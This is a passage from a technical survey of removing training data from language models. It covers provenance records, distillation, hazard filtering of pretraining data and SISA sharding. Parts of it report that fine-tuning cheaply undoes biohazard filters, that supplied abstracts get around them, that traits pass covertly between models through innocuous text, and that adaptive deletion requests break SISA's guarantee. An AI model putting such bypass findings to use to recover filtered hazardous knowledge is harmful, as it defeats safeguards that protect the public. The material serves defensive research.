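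It is far better to record the link between a synthetic text and its source when the model writes the text. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) lists what to keep for each synthetic item: hashes, the source text and how the developer selected it, the generating model, the prompt and settings, whether the item passed the filters, and the training runs that used it. The pipeline also has to preserve links across several steps. OriginBlame records only the direct link from raw source to final output. If one model summarises an article and another writes questions from the summary, the developer has to pass the article's identifier through both steps, or the questions can't be traced back to the article.

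### One article and its nineteen items

Suppose one of the publisher's articles is in the licensed archive. The training data also contains two identical reposts, the four altered reposts from the table above, and three pages that quote 60 words each. The developer's own models have produced a Spanish translation, a summary, and six questions based on the summary. The developer's crawler has also collected a summary that a news aggregator generated with its own model and published, which brings the total to 19 items.

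| Search rule | What it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Source field | The archive copy | 1 |
| Same hash | Two identical reposts | 3 |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | The repost with an added notice | 4 |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | The other three altered reposts | 7 |
| A shared run of 50 tokens | Three pages with quotations | 10 |
| One step along the recorded links | The translation and the summary | 12 |
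| All recorded links | Six questions | 18 |
| Search by meaning | The aggregator's summary, if the judge recognises it | 19 |

If the similarity threshold stayed at 0.8, the quotation search would still find two of the three missing reposts. It would miss the one with every twentieth word replaced, whose longest run of unchanged words is 19.

The developer should look for copies before following the links, because its summarising model may have worked from a repost. The developer then has to check each new item for copies and links until it finds no more. The search by meaning would probably also find other newspapers' own reports of the same event, which the publisher has no right to withdraw. The lawyers have to decide whether the three quotations must be removed. If so, the developer can cut 60 words and keep the rest of each page.

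### From one model to the next

The record of training runs identifies the models that used these items directly, but the items also influenced every model built from those. For a fine-tuned model, exact removal means first removing the items from the parent model and then repeating the fine-tuning. Some developers merge models by averaging their weights. Suppose the toy model from the first section, whose weight is 3.5, is merged equally with a model whose weight is 1. The merged weight is 2.25. Exact removal changes the toy model's weight to 2, and repeating the merge gives 1.5. Repeating a merge takes almost no computation if the developer kept the other model and the proportions used.

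Public records of models' parentage are poor. According to *modelDNA* (2026), the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, and an earlier study found that more than 60% of models there had no documented parent. *modelDNA* offers a partial remedy by inferring a model's parents and merge proportions from samples of its weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models and found that licences tend to become more permissive, and descriptions shorter, from parent to child. A restriction on the original model can therefore be missing from its descendants' pages.

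Models trained by distillation are even harder to trace. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of another model, its teacher. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, so it leaves out students.

### Whether a student has to go too

Suppose the teacher trained on the withdrawn articles and the student saw only the teacher's answers. Exact removal from the whole pipeline would have to include the student, because a teacher that had never seen the articles would have answered slightly differently. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) describes a method that includes this step. After removing data from part of a teacher, the method regenerates the affected outputs, returns the student that learned from them to an earlier state, and retrains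 it from there.

Developers with a less strict obligation than exact removal still need to consider which facts reach the new model through the teacher's text. Facts get through easily if the text states them. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, invented patient records and planted a made-up drug name in 100 of them. They had a model paraphrase the records and then trained another model on the result. Plain paraphrases kept the drug names, and the trained model learned them. Software that removes names and addresses gave little protection because the drug name is neither. Telling the paraphrasing model to replace unusual details worked much better, but it offers no formal guarantee.

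Traits can pass from one model to another through text that never mentions them, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers sometimes comes to prefer cats as well. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found the same effect with accurate paraphrases of ordinary text. The student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and a preference could pass even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Reading or filtering the text would not have revealed that it carried the preference.

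The effect depends heavily on how closely the teacher and student are related. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of number experiments on models of 160 million to about a billion parameters. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control model, and the median rise among those was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of pretraining data differed, 19% did, and the median rise was 0.8 points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model in either direction.

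Another experiment by Tang and colleagues is closer to the removal problem. They gave the teacher a preference for bears by training it on synthetic documents about how much people love them. The student never trained on those documents. It wrote continuations of ordinary text, which the researchers screened for references to bears, and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. It still acquired the preference. When the researchers removed the statements about bears from the teacher's documents, the transfer became negligible. So documents can influence a model that never trained on them, at least when there are many and they all make the same point. None of these experiments measured how much of a single ordinary article's influence passes from teacher to student.

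On this evidence, a developer should retrain any student that shares a base model with the affected teacher. For a student with a different base, the developer could search the teacher's outputs for the articles' wording and facts, test the student for them too, and retrain it if either check finds any. That would probably satisfy a publisher worried about copying, but it isn't exact removal, and the developer shouldn't describe it that way.

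### Models whose holders never had the data

Many companies run models that somebody else trained. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes supply chains in which each company typically knows only its immediate neighbours. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model has no access to the pretraining data, so when a patient asks for erasure it can't search that data or retrain the base model. The French data protection authority, CNIL, wants organisations to judge what a model has stored by examining the model itself, but accepts that they generally can't identify a particular person in a model today. Grasshoff and colleagues worry that this could become a loophole. A company would be better off knowing nothing about its model's origins.

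The original developer is better placed to act, especially if it hosts the model. If it gave the weights to particular customers, CNIL expects it to send them the new version and, where necessary, require them by contract to use it. If the weights are public, the developer is legally required only to take reasonable steps to inform others. Public weights can spread widely, and Meta's open Llama models have been downloaded more than a billion times.

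Models that customers built on the old base model are still affected by the removed data after the developer releases a new one. Each customer has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new model, so it needs to have kept its data and settings. It also needs to have kept the hash of the base model it started from. The developer can then publish the hashes of the affected releases, and customers can check whether theirs is among them without seeing the training data.

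### When the record is itself personal data

A record that can be used to find everything a person wrote is itself sensitive. OriginBlame stores contributors' names and email addresses. Xue suggests that operators with sensitive data replace these with an identifier and keep the key to the identifiers in a separate encrypted file. But the identifier is a plain hash of the name and email address, so anyone who knows both can recompute it and look up the person. Mixing a secret value into the hash would prevent this. Search indexes carry a similar risk, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace can make personal data in the training set easier to find.

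The list of past erasure requests is sensitive too. The developer needs it when restoring an old checkpoint, and also to recognise an erased page if the crawler finds it again. It would often be enough to store the date of the request and a keyed hash of the page, without a name, but the hash would stop matching if even a comma on the page changed. Storing more would catch more copies, but would also mean keeping more information about someone who asked to be deleted.

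Under Article 11 of the GDPR, organisations need not collect extra information just to identify people in order to comply with the regulation. Grasshoff and colleagues interpret the article more strictly, as prohibiting such collection. Either way, a developer does not have to index everyone named in its training data in case one of them contacts it.

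## Deciding what to leave out before training

A developer who leaves a document out of training doesn't have to remove it later. If the developer also leaves out its copies and any text that models wrote from it, the model is trained only on the retain set, which is what exact removal requires. Filtering takes the least work of any way to meet that requirement, but the developer has to choose what to drop before anyone has asked for its removal, and the model loses whatever it would have learned from the document.

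### Sorting the sources

A developer can leave a source out, mix it into the general training data, or use it to train only a part of the model that can be deleted later. The choice depends mainly on how much the source improves the model and how likely someone is to withdraw it.

Suppose mixing in a source is worth $200,000 to the developer, and removing it afterwards would take a $10 million retraining run. Holding it back keeps three-quarters of the value and costs $20,000 to set up, after which deletion is free, so holding back is worth $130,000. Mixing in is worth $200,000 minus $10 million times the chance of withdrawal, so it is the better choice only if that chance is below 0.7%. If the source were worth just $20,000, holding it back would lose $5,000, so the developer should mix it in if the chance of withdrawal is below 0.2% and otherwise leave it out.

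These values are invented, and real ones would be much harder to estimate. Small risks also add up. If 1,000 independent sources each have a 0.5% chance of withdrawal, the chance of at least one withdrawal is over 99%.

The three invented requests from earlier need different treatment. The publisher's licence has an end date, so the developer should hold the articles back or leave them out. Pages that mention private individuals are too numerous and too small to hold back one by one, so most will be mixed in with the other training data. The developer can still drop pages that mention people who have already objected, and delete personal details that the model doesn't need. The developer should leave out virology papers, or hold them back if some vetted users need them. Nobody has a complete list of those papers, so the developer needs a filter to find them.

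### How a hazard filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such a filter. The researchers wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. As a safer stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and 24,453 research papers on the same subjects.

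First, a simple text search checks every training document for 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted terms from about 15,000 of the papers, and the researchers kept the ones that were much more common in these papers than in general biology. About 92% of the training documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data.

The remaining 8% go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples. It reads each document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is hazardous. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the filter drops the document.

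The whole process used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Running the classifier over the data took less than a third of that, and producing and labelling the classifier's training examples took most of the rest.

Keywords alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a varied test set, but only 44% of the documents they flagged were hazardous. That share would be lower on the web, where hazardous documents are much rarer than in the test set, which was more than a third hazardous. The classifier clears many of the harmless documents that the keywords flag, but it also clears some hazardous ones. O'Brien and colleagues set its threshold at a probability of only about 1%, which removed 5% of the documents from the last stage of training. A threshold of 50% would have removed only 2%.

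### How much the models failed to learn

To test the filter, O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens contained more science and more examples of following instructions. Guessing would score 25% on either hazard test in the table. The completion test compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, without listing the options in the prompt.

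| Filter | Documents removed, main stage | Documents removed, last stage | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, completion | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the last stage | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering brought the completion scores down to about chance and had little effect on general ability. The multiple-choice scores stayed well above chance, perhaps partly because models can learn shortcuts for such tests. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers had dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may have remained.

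Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without a filter for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so this removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance, with no significant loss in science, code, prose or mathematics. A stricter threshold would have removed more, but an overly aggressive filter mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

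Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in testing but filter poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier in their preliminary test. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazard test than a model trained without any filter. They suspect that the preliminary test was misleading because it used model-written documents, which differed from real web pages. This kind of mistake is expensive because the developer may not notice it until the end of a long training run.

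Both studies removed whole documents, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, which let them cut a sentence about a disease from a news story and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation when they removed whole documents, and 1/7,000 when they removed tokens. When both methods reduced medical performance equally, removing tokens also reduced performance on biology less.

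Token filtering isn't always exact removal, however. In one version, the model isn't trained to predict the medical tokens but still reads them, so they can influence the weights by affecting how it learns to predict the words that follow. Replacing the tokens with a placeholder avoids this and was also more effective.

### Fine-tuning and prompts

Anyone who has the weights can try to teach the model what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning their filtered models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't increase the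 filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

Undoing a filter is still cheap even if it takes ten times as much training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computation. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the attacker's main difficulty is getting good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. This is a fair point about unpublished expert knowledge, but the papers in their own experiment came from PubMed, a public database.

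Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of attack on protein models, which predict the building blocks of proteins much as language models predict words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The models got worse at predicting viral sequences and stayed about as good at others. For the largest model, $47 to $79 of computing time restored the lost ability. The developers of two openly released biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had excluded viral data from training. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. That justification now looks weak for models of this size, at least where attackers can get the excluded sequences.

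The kind of filter also affects how much harder filtering makes it to restore a removed ability. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering was barely better than RMU, the unlearning method described earlier. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to recover its medical ability, while the model with token removal needed 13 times as many.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further by training on filtered data and periodically pushing the model away from predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This may suit a safety team, but it wouldn't satisfy a publisher or anyone else entitled to exact removal, because the unwanted text has still influenced the weights.

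Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they could still understand facts they hadn't learned in training. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. For a model that can search the web, filtering therefore helps mainly with information that is hard to find there. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could look up easily found information without the model.

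### Filters on production models

Developers rarely publish enough detail to show whether their filters work. In August 2026, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* listed filtering as one of five current safeguard practices. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the documents published with models often omit how much data the developer removed. They also cite a result from OpenAI, whose filter was ineffective on its open model gpt-oss.

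Some production filters don't yet target particular hazards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the model's training text. Beam's developers say that filters for individual harms will come later.

### Documents that the filter misses

Critics of filtering argue that good labels take a lot of resources to produce and are never perfect. The resources needed seem manageable, given the 0.83% in *Deep Ignorance*, but when Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. When Roland and colleagues left half their data unlabelled and treated it as ordinary text, the filtered model did as well on the excluded subjects as a normal model 85% of the way through training. Some designs with removable neurons tolerate missing labels better.

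A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold and discard more text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough to learn the wanted subjects from what is left, though performance fell on wanted and unwanted subjects alike. Discarding text may also do more harm as computing power grows faster than the supply of data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which deals with filtering for quality, not hazards, found that with enough computation, training on unfiltered data can give the best results.

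A more serious worry is that a very capable model could learn a hazardous skill from the few documents that filtering misses. GPT-2, an early language model, set a mild precedent by picking up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In experiments so far, though, filtering has had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford saw this up to 1.8 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. Frontier models are far larger, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether they would need more thorough filtering.

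The trend is also less reassuring than it sounds, because these studies compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. As models get larger, filtered ones can fall further behind unfiltered ones and still become more dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it.

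### Knowledge shared with ordinary science

Even a perfect filter does not remove what a model can infer from harmless text. Filtering sharply reduced the largest protein model's accuracy on mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but had almost no effect on its accuracy for the influenza family. A model that has learned how proteins work in general can evidently predict a good deal about viruses absent from its training data.

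*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in Evo 2. The researchers trained a simple classifier on just 37 examples to predict how virulent influenza strains are. The classifier did 77% better with Evo 2's internal signals than with an ordinary language model's, even though Evo 2's data had been filtered. The researchers had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the filter may still have removed a lot.

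Leaving out a broad field seems to work better than leaving out a narrow topic. The broader cut is more acceptable for virology than for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) raises a different objection, that a model needs to know hazardous material to recognise and refuse requests for it. Its method keeps the material in training and puts a special marker before each hazardous sentence. This is suppression, since the knowledge stays in the weights. Rathi and Radford's results partly contradict the objection. After training to refuse medical questions, their model with token removal refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token-level filtering may therefore avoid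 the problem, at least when the model only has to recognise a whole subject, since filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another.

### Users who need the knowledge

A vaccine researcher may have good reason to ask about viruses that a developer has filtered out of the training data, and the developer can't restore that knowledge by changing a setting. Training a separate model for each group of users would work, but each model would need its own full training run. Roland and colleagues needed five runs for five combinations of subjects.

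Rathi and Radford suggest giving trusted users a copy of the model that has been trained on the missing material. They found that this training would be reasonably efficient for a developer, and expect it to remain quite expensive for an attacker. Both are hard to achieve at once, because an attacker with the weights and similar data can run the same training. The suggestion makes more sense if the developer never releases the weights. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users of a hosted model access to a database of hazardous papers. A filtered model can still use what is in its prompt, though reading a few papers is unlikely to replace a thorough knowledge of the field.

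Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from September describes Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, as the same model with different safeguards. Vetted users face looser restrictions in biology and security, but the public version has the same knowledge in its weights, so its safety depends on the safeguards and on keeping the weights secret. A developer could instead give the public a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge, without paying for a second full training run. It could filter the hazardous data out of the main run and then train a separate copy on that data for vetted users, or it could use the data to train only a separable part of a single model.

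## Training separate models on separate shards of data

A developer can't filter out every web page that might later lead to an erasure request, but it can limit how much of the system each page influences. The best-known way to do this is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed.

### How SISA works

The developer randomly splits the training data into S equal shards, with each example in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models never share gradients or weights, so an example can influence only the model trained on its shard.

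The developer also divides each shard into R slices. It trains the model on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, then trains it on the first two slices together and saves another, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard.

Every model makes a prediction, and the system combines them by voting or averaging. Suppose three models judge whether a photo shows a cat, and they put the probability at 55%, 55% and 10%. A vote gives "cat" by two to one, but the average is 40%, so averaging gives "not a cat". Averaging takes account of how confident each model is. On the hard ImageNet task, using it instead of voting reduced the mean loss in top-5 accuracy from 16.14 to 11.77 percentage points, though it made little difference on easy tasks. Bourtoule and colleagues also tried training another model to decide how much weight to give each shard's model. The gains were modest, and the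 developer would have to retrain that model too if someone withdrew an example it had trained on.

To remove an example, the developer deletes it from its slice, loads the last checkpoint saved before training on that slice, and retrains that shard's model from there. The other models weren't trained on the example, so they don't need retraining.

### What a removal costs

Bourtoule and colleagues measure the cost of a removal by how many examples the developer has to process again. A single request affects one shard, so without slicing it costs 1/S of a full training run. For several requests, consider the chance that a particular shard escapes. It escapes one random request with probability 1 − 1/S, and K random requests with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. If the developer handles all K together, the expected share of training it has to repeat is therefore

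1 − (1 − 1/S)^K.

With 20 shards, the expected share that must be retrained is 5% for one request, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings disappear at about three requests per shard. With 20 shards, that is 60 requests, which would require retraining an expected 95% of the shards.

With S shards, handling each removal request separately takes about 1/S of the compute of a full training run, so 100 requests with 20 shards would take almost as much compute as five full runs. Handling requests in batches takes less compute, but the first person to ask has to wait for the batch to fill.

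The 1,000 erasure requests a year from the earlier example would be hard to handle this way. They came in about 17 batches of nearly 60 people. If each person appears on five pages, a batch covers about 300 pages, which would almost certainly include data from all 20 shards. With 1,000 shards, each batch would affect about 26% of them, and the retraining over the year would add up to about 4.4 full training runs. But each model would have only a thousandth of the data to learn from.

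Slicing reduces retraining further, but not by much. With four slices and the same number of passes at each stage, the stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of work, or 10 in total. A deletion request requires repeating all 10 units if the data is in the first slice, 9 if it is in the second, 7 in the third and 4 in the fourth. The average is 7.5 units, or 75% of the shard's training.

For R slices, the total work is R(R + 1)/2 units. A request in slice r saves the stages before it, which is r(r − 1)/2 units, and the average of this over all slices is (R² − 1)/6. Dividing the average saving by the total gives (R − 1)/(3R), so the expected cost is

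1 − (R − 1)/(3R) = 2/3 + 1/(3R)

of the shard's training. Slicing alone can therefore never save more than a third on average, however many checkpoints the developer keeps, because the later stages contain most of the work. It saves less when several requests hit the same shard, since the developer has to restart from the earliest affected slice. With many slices, two requests cost about 83% of the shard's training on average, and three cost 90%.

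### Grouping data that is likely to go

A developer who can guess where removal requests will come from can retrain much less than with a random split. Suppose 90% of requests concern 10% of the data, and the developer puts that 10% in two of its 20 shards. The table shows the expected share of training that must be repeated if the shards are not sliced.

| Requests in the batch | Random split | Likely withdrawals in two shards |
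|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 19% |
| 60 | 95% | 36% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 48% |

Grouping doesn't help with a single request, which affects one shard either way. With larger batches, most requests affect the same two shards, and the developer retrains each only once.

If the publisher's 40,000 articles were split at random, they would be in all 20 shards, and withdrawing them would mean retraining everything. If the developer keeps them together in one shard, it only has to retrain that shard's model, which is 5% of a full run. Reposts on other websites would have to go in the same shard, so the developer needs to find them before splitting the data. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) deals with a similar problem in image classifiers, where removing a whole class from an ordinary model requires retraining all of it.

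Bourtoule and colleagues tested grouping data by deletion risk, using a hypothetical company with users in three countries. A tenth of its data came from a country whose users were five to ten times as likely to request deletion as users elsewhere. The procedure sorts examples by how likely they are to be withdrawn and fills each shard until its expected number of requests reaches a limit, so shards with riskier data are smaller. This reduced retraining, but accuracy at reading house numbers was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for equal random shards.

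The grouping rule can also undermine exact removal. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, point out that if the developer forms shards by clustering the data, removing one source may change the clusters, and the developer may have to rerun the whole procedure. Strictly speaking, sorting examples and filling shards up to a limit has the same weakness, because deleting one example can move others into a different shard. A fixed rule, such as putting everything from one publisher in shard 7, avoids this.

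### The original experiments

The 2019 experiments used image and shopping data, with 20 shards of 50 slices each. They compared SISA with retraining one model on all the data except the forget set, which was about 0.003% of the total in every case. The "predicted" column uses the cost formulas above, allowing for several requests in one shard.

| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up reported | Speed-up predicted | Accuracy lost |
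|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | 4.2 times | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | 2.2 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 1.4 times | 19.45 points (top-5) |
| Mini-ImageNet (a smaller version) | 4 | 8.01 times | 7.9 times | 16.7 points |

ImageNet's speed-up was small because it is the largest of these datasets, so removing the same percentage of it means more requests, which affect more of the 20 shards. The predicted speed-up depends only on the numbers of requests, shards and slices, not on how hard the task is. The difficulty of the task affects accuracy, since each shard has only about 64 pictures of each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

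Bourtoule and colleagues expected real request rates to be far lower. They cite a study of requests to Google under Europe's right to be forgotten, which suggests a rate of about one in a million. At that rate, a dataset of a billion pages would still produce 1,000 requests, and limiting the computation needed for removal takes more shards as requests increase.

SISA saves little time when a larger share of the data is deleted. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) removed 5% to 30% of a set of handwritten digits and assumed that every shard needed an update. SISA then took about as long as full retraining.

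### Why language models are harder to shard

A twentieth of SVHN is still about 30,000 pictures of ten digits, which is plenty for learning to recognize them. But much of what a language model learns appears in only a few documents, which may all be in one or two shards. Suppose one of 20 models has learned a date and gives the right token a probability of 90%, while the other 19 each give it 1%. The average is about 5%, so the system will probably answer wrongly. Training the models separately also loses the benefits of joint learning, which *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a loss of synergy between training examples.

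Combining answers is also harder with language models than with classifiers. Classifiers choose one label from a fixed list, so they can vote once. Two language models will almost never write the same paragraph, so the system has to average their probabilities for the next token, choose a token, give it to every model, and repeat until the answer is complete. This means each model has to continue text that it might never have written itself.

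All of these models have to run for every token. According to *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024), splitting the data between n models divides the compute needed for removal by about n, but multiplies the compute needed to answer questions by n. This is a poor trade for a popular chatbot. Suppose training costs $10 million and a year of serving one model also costs $10 million. Serving 20 models of the same size would cost an extra $190 million a year, while each removal that affected one shard would save $9.5 million. The developer would need 20 such removals a year to break even. It could avoid the extra serving cost by making each model a twentieth of the size, but a small model trained on a twentieth of the data would be much worse.

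Storage seems a much smaller problem for SISA than serving, although critics also object to it. Lizzo and Heck give it as one reason why SISA is "rarely practical for modern LLMs". A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model, with its optimizer state, takes up about a terabyte, so saving 50 checkpoints for each of 20 shards would take about a petabyte. That would cost about $23,000 a month at the lowest cloud price that Bourtoule and colleagues quoted in 2019, which is very little next to the cost of training one model of this size, let alone 20.

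Slicing has another drawback for text because the model trains on the early slices repeatedly. *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) found that accuracy fell with 16 slices per shard on small text datasets, probably because the models overfitted the slices. Large language models usually go through most of their data only about once, so a developer can save checkpoints during training without repeating earlier slices. This also works for a single large training run without shards.

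### Uneven errors

Sharding can affect some groups of people more than others. If a dataset contains 100 posts about a small religion and is split into 20 shards, each shard gets about five of those posts, which may be too few for its model to learn that mentioning the religion isn't abusive.

Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (*FairSISA*, 2023) tested sharding on language models that classify social media posts as toxic or normal. They fine-tuned three small models, BERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT2, on about 20,000 posts split into one, three, five or seven shards. They measured fairness by equalized odds, which requires a classifier to catch toxic posts at the same rate, and wrongly flag normal posts at the same rate, in two groups, such as posts that mention religion and posts that don't.

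Accuracy generally fell as the number of shards rose. Fairness varied widely and was sometimes worse than with a single model. For example, BERT with three shards was consistently less fair on religion.

Kadhe and colleagues repaired the predictions without retraining the models. Their method changes some predicted labels at random, with probabilities chosen to equalise the error rates between the groups. Correcting each model's predictions before the vote generally gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and correcting the result after the vote generally gave the worst. They also designed a correction that considers every possible combination of votes and is provably the most accurate correction that satisfies equalised odds. However, it needs 2^(S+1) variables for S shards, which is 256 for seven shards but more than two million for 20.

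These repairs only work for classifiers, since a chatbot's paragraph has no label to change. The developer also has to estimate the probabilities from labelled examples. If someone later withdraws one of those examples, exact removal requires re-estimating the probabilities.

Putting data that is likely to be withdrawn in the same shards could make the unfairness worse. Kadhe and colleagues tried an uneven split, with one balanced shard and the rest of the posts divided among the others. Before the repairs, the differences in error rates were much larger than with a random split, though the repairs reduced them considerably. If members of one group are more likely to ask for deletion, a developer who sorts data by deletion risk may put most of that group's data in a few small shards.

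### Requests that depend on the model

SISA's guarantee assumes that deletion requests are independent of how the developer split the data. But a security researcher might publish an attack that reveals some of the people in a model's training data, and those people might then ask for deletion. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) show in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that the guarantee can fail when requests depend on what the model reveals.

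Their simplest example uses a dataset of 300 different items, each appearing twice, with the 600 copies split at random among three shards. Each model can label only the items in its own shard and gives no answer for the rest, and the system takes a majority vote. If an item's two copies are in different shards, two models output the correct label and the system gets it right. This happens for about 200 of the items. Someone then requests the deletion of exactly those 200. Each of the remaining 100 has both copies in the same shard, so only one model can label it, and the system gets all 100 wrong. Retraining from scratch on the same 100 items would split them at random again, and the system would get about 67 right.

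SISA doesn't achieve exact removal in this case. The models no longer contain anything from the deleted items, but the system behaves in a way that training without those items would almost never produce.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked real image classifiers with two and six shards, assuming that the developer had published every shard's model. They guessed that each training picture belonged to the shard whose model gave the correct label the highest probability. They then deleted the pictures they had assigned to half of the shards and checked whether those shards' models became less accurate than the others. This would happen half the time after a fresh random split, but it happened significantly more often with SISA.

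Their repair has two main parts. The developer draws each shard independently, so an example may end up in several shards or in none. It also adds randomness to the published predictions, in line with differential privacy, so that they reveal little about the split. Each prediction still reveals a little, so after a certain number the developer has to draw new shards and retrain everything. If ε and δ set the total privacy budget and ε′ is the amount each prediction uses, that number is

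ε² / (8 ε′² ln(1/δ)), rounded down.

With ε at 0.5, δ at one in a million and ε′ at 0.001, the developer gets 2,261 predictions. A language model makes a prediction for every token, so it would use these up in a few pages of text. The predictions would also be nearly useless, because with one standard way of adding the randomness, a label that all 20 models voted for would beat the only alternative barely more than half the time. Gupta and colleagues admit that their guarantees won't be useful in most realistic settings. Adding modest noise during training did stop their attack on the image classifiers with only a small loss of accuracy, but it didn't give a useful provable guarantee.

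A developer can avoid the problem by making the procedure deterministic. Gupta and colleagues note that deterministic methods already withstand such requests. The developer could assign each document to a shard by a set rule, such as a hash of its web domain, and fix every source of randomness in training. Retraining the affected shards would then give the same weights as rerunning the whole procedure without the deleted data.

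*Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves that a method can satisfy Gupta and colleagues' definition and still expose deleted records. For example, someone could learn a record from the old model and then choose later deletions so that the remaining data encodes that record. A model trained only on the remaining data could then reveal it.

### Merging the models into one

Since the main cost of sharding a language model is running many models at once, several researchers have tried to combine them. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (2025) averages the weights of the shard models to get a single model for speech tasks, which costs no more to run than an ordinary one. (A developer can also save on serving by training only a small adapter for each shard, on top of a shared base model.)

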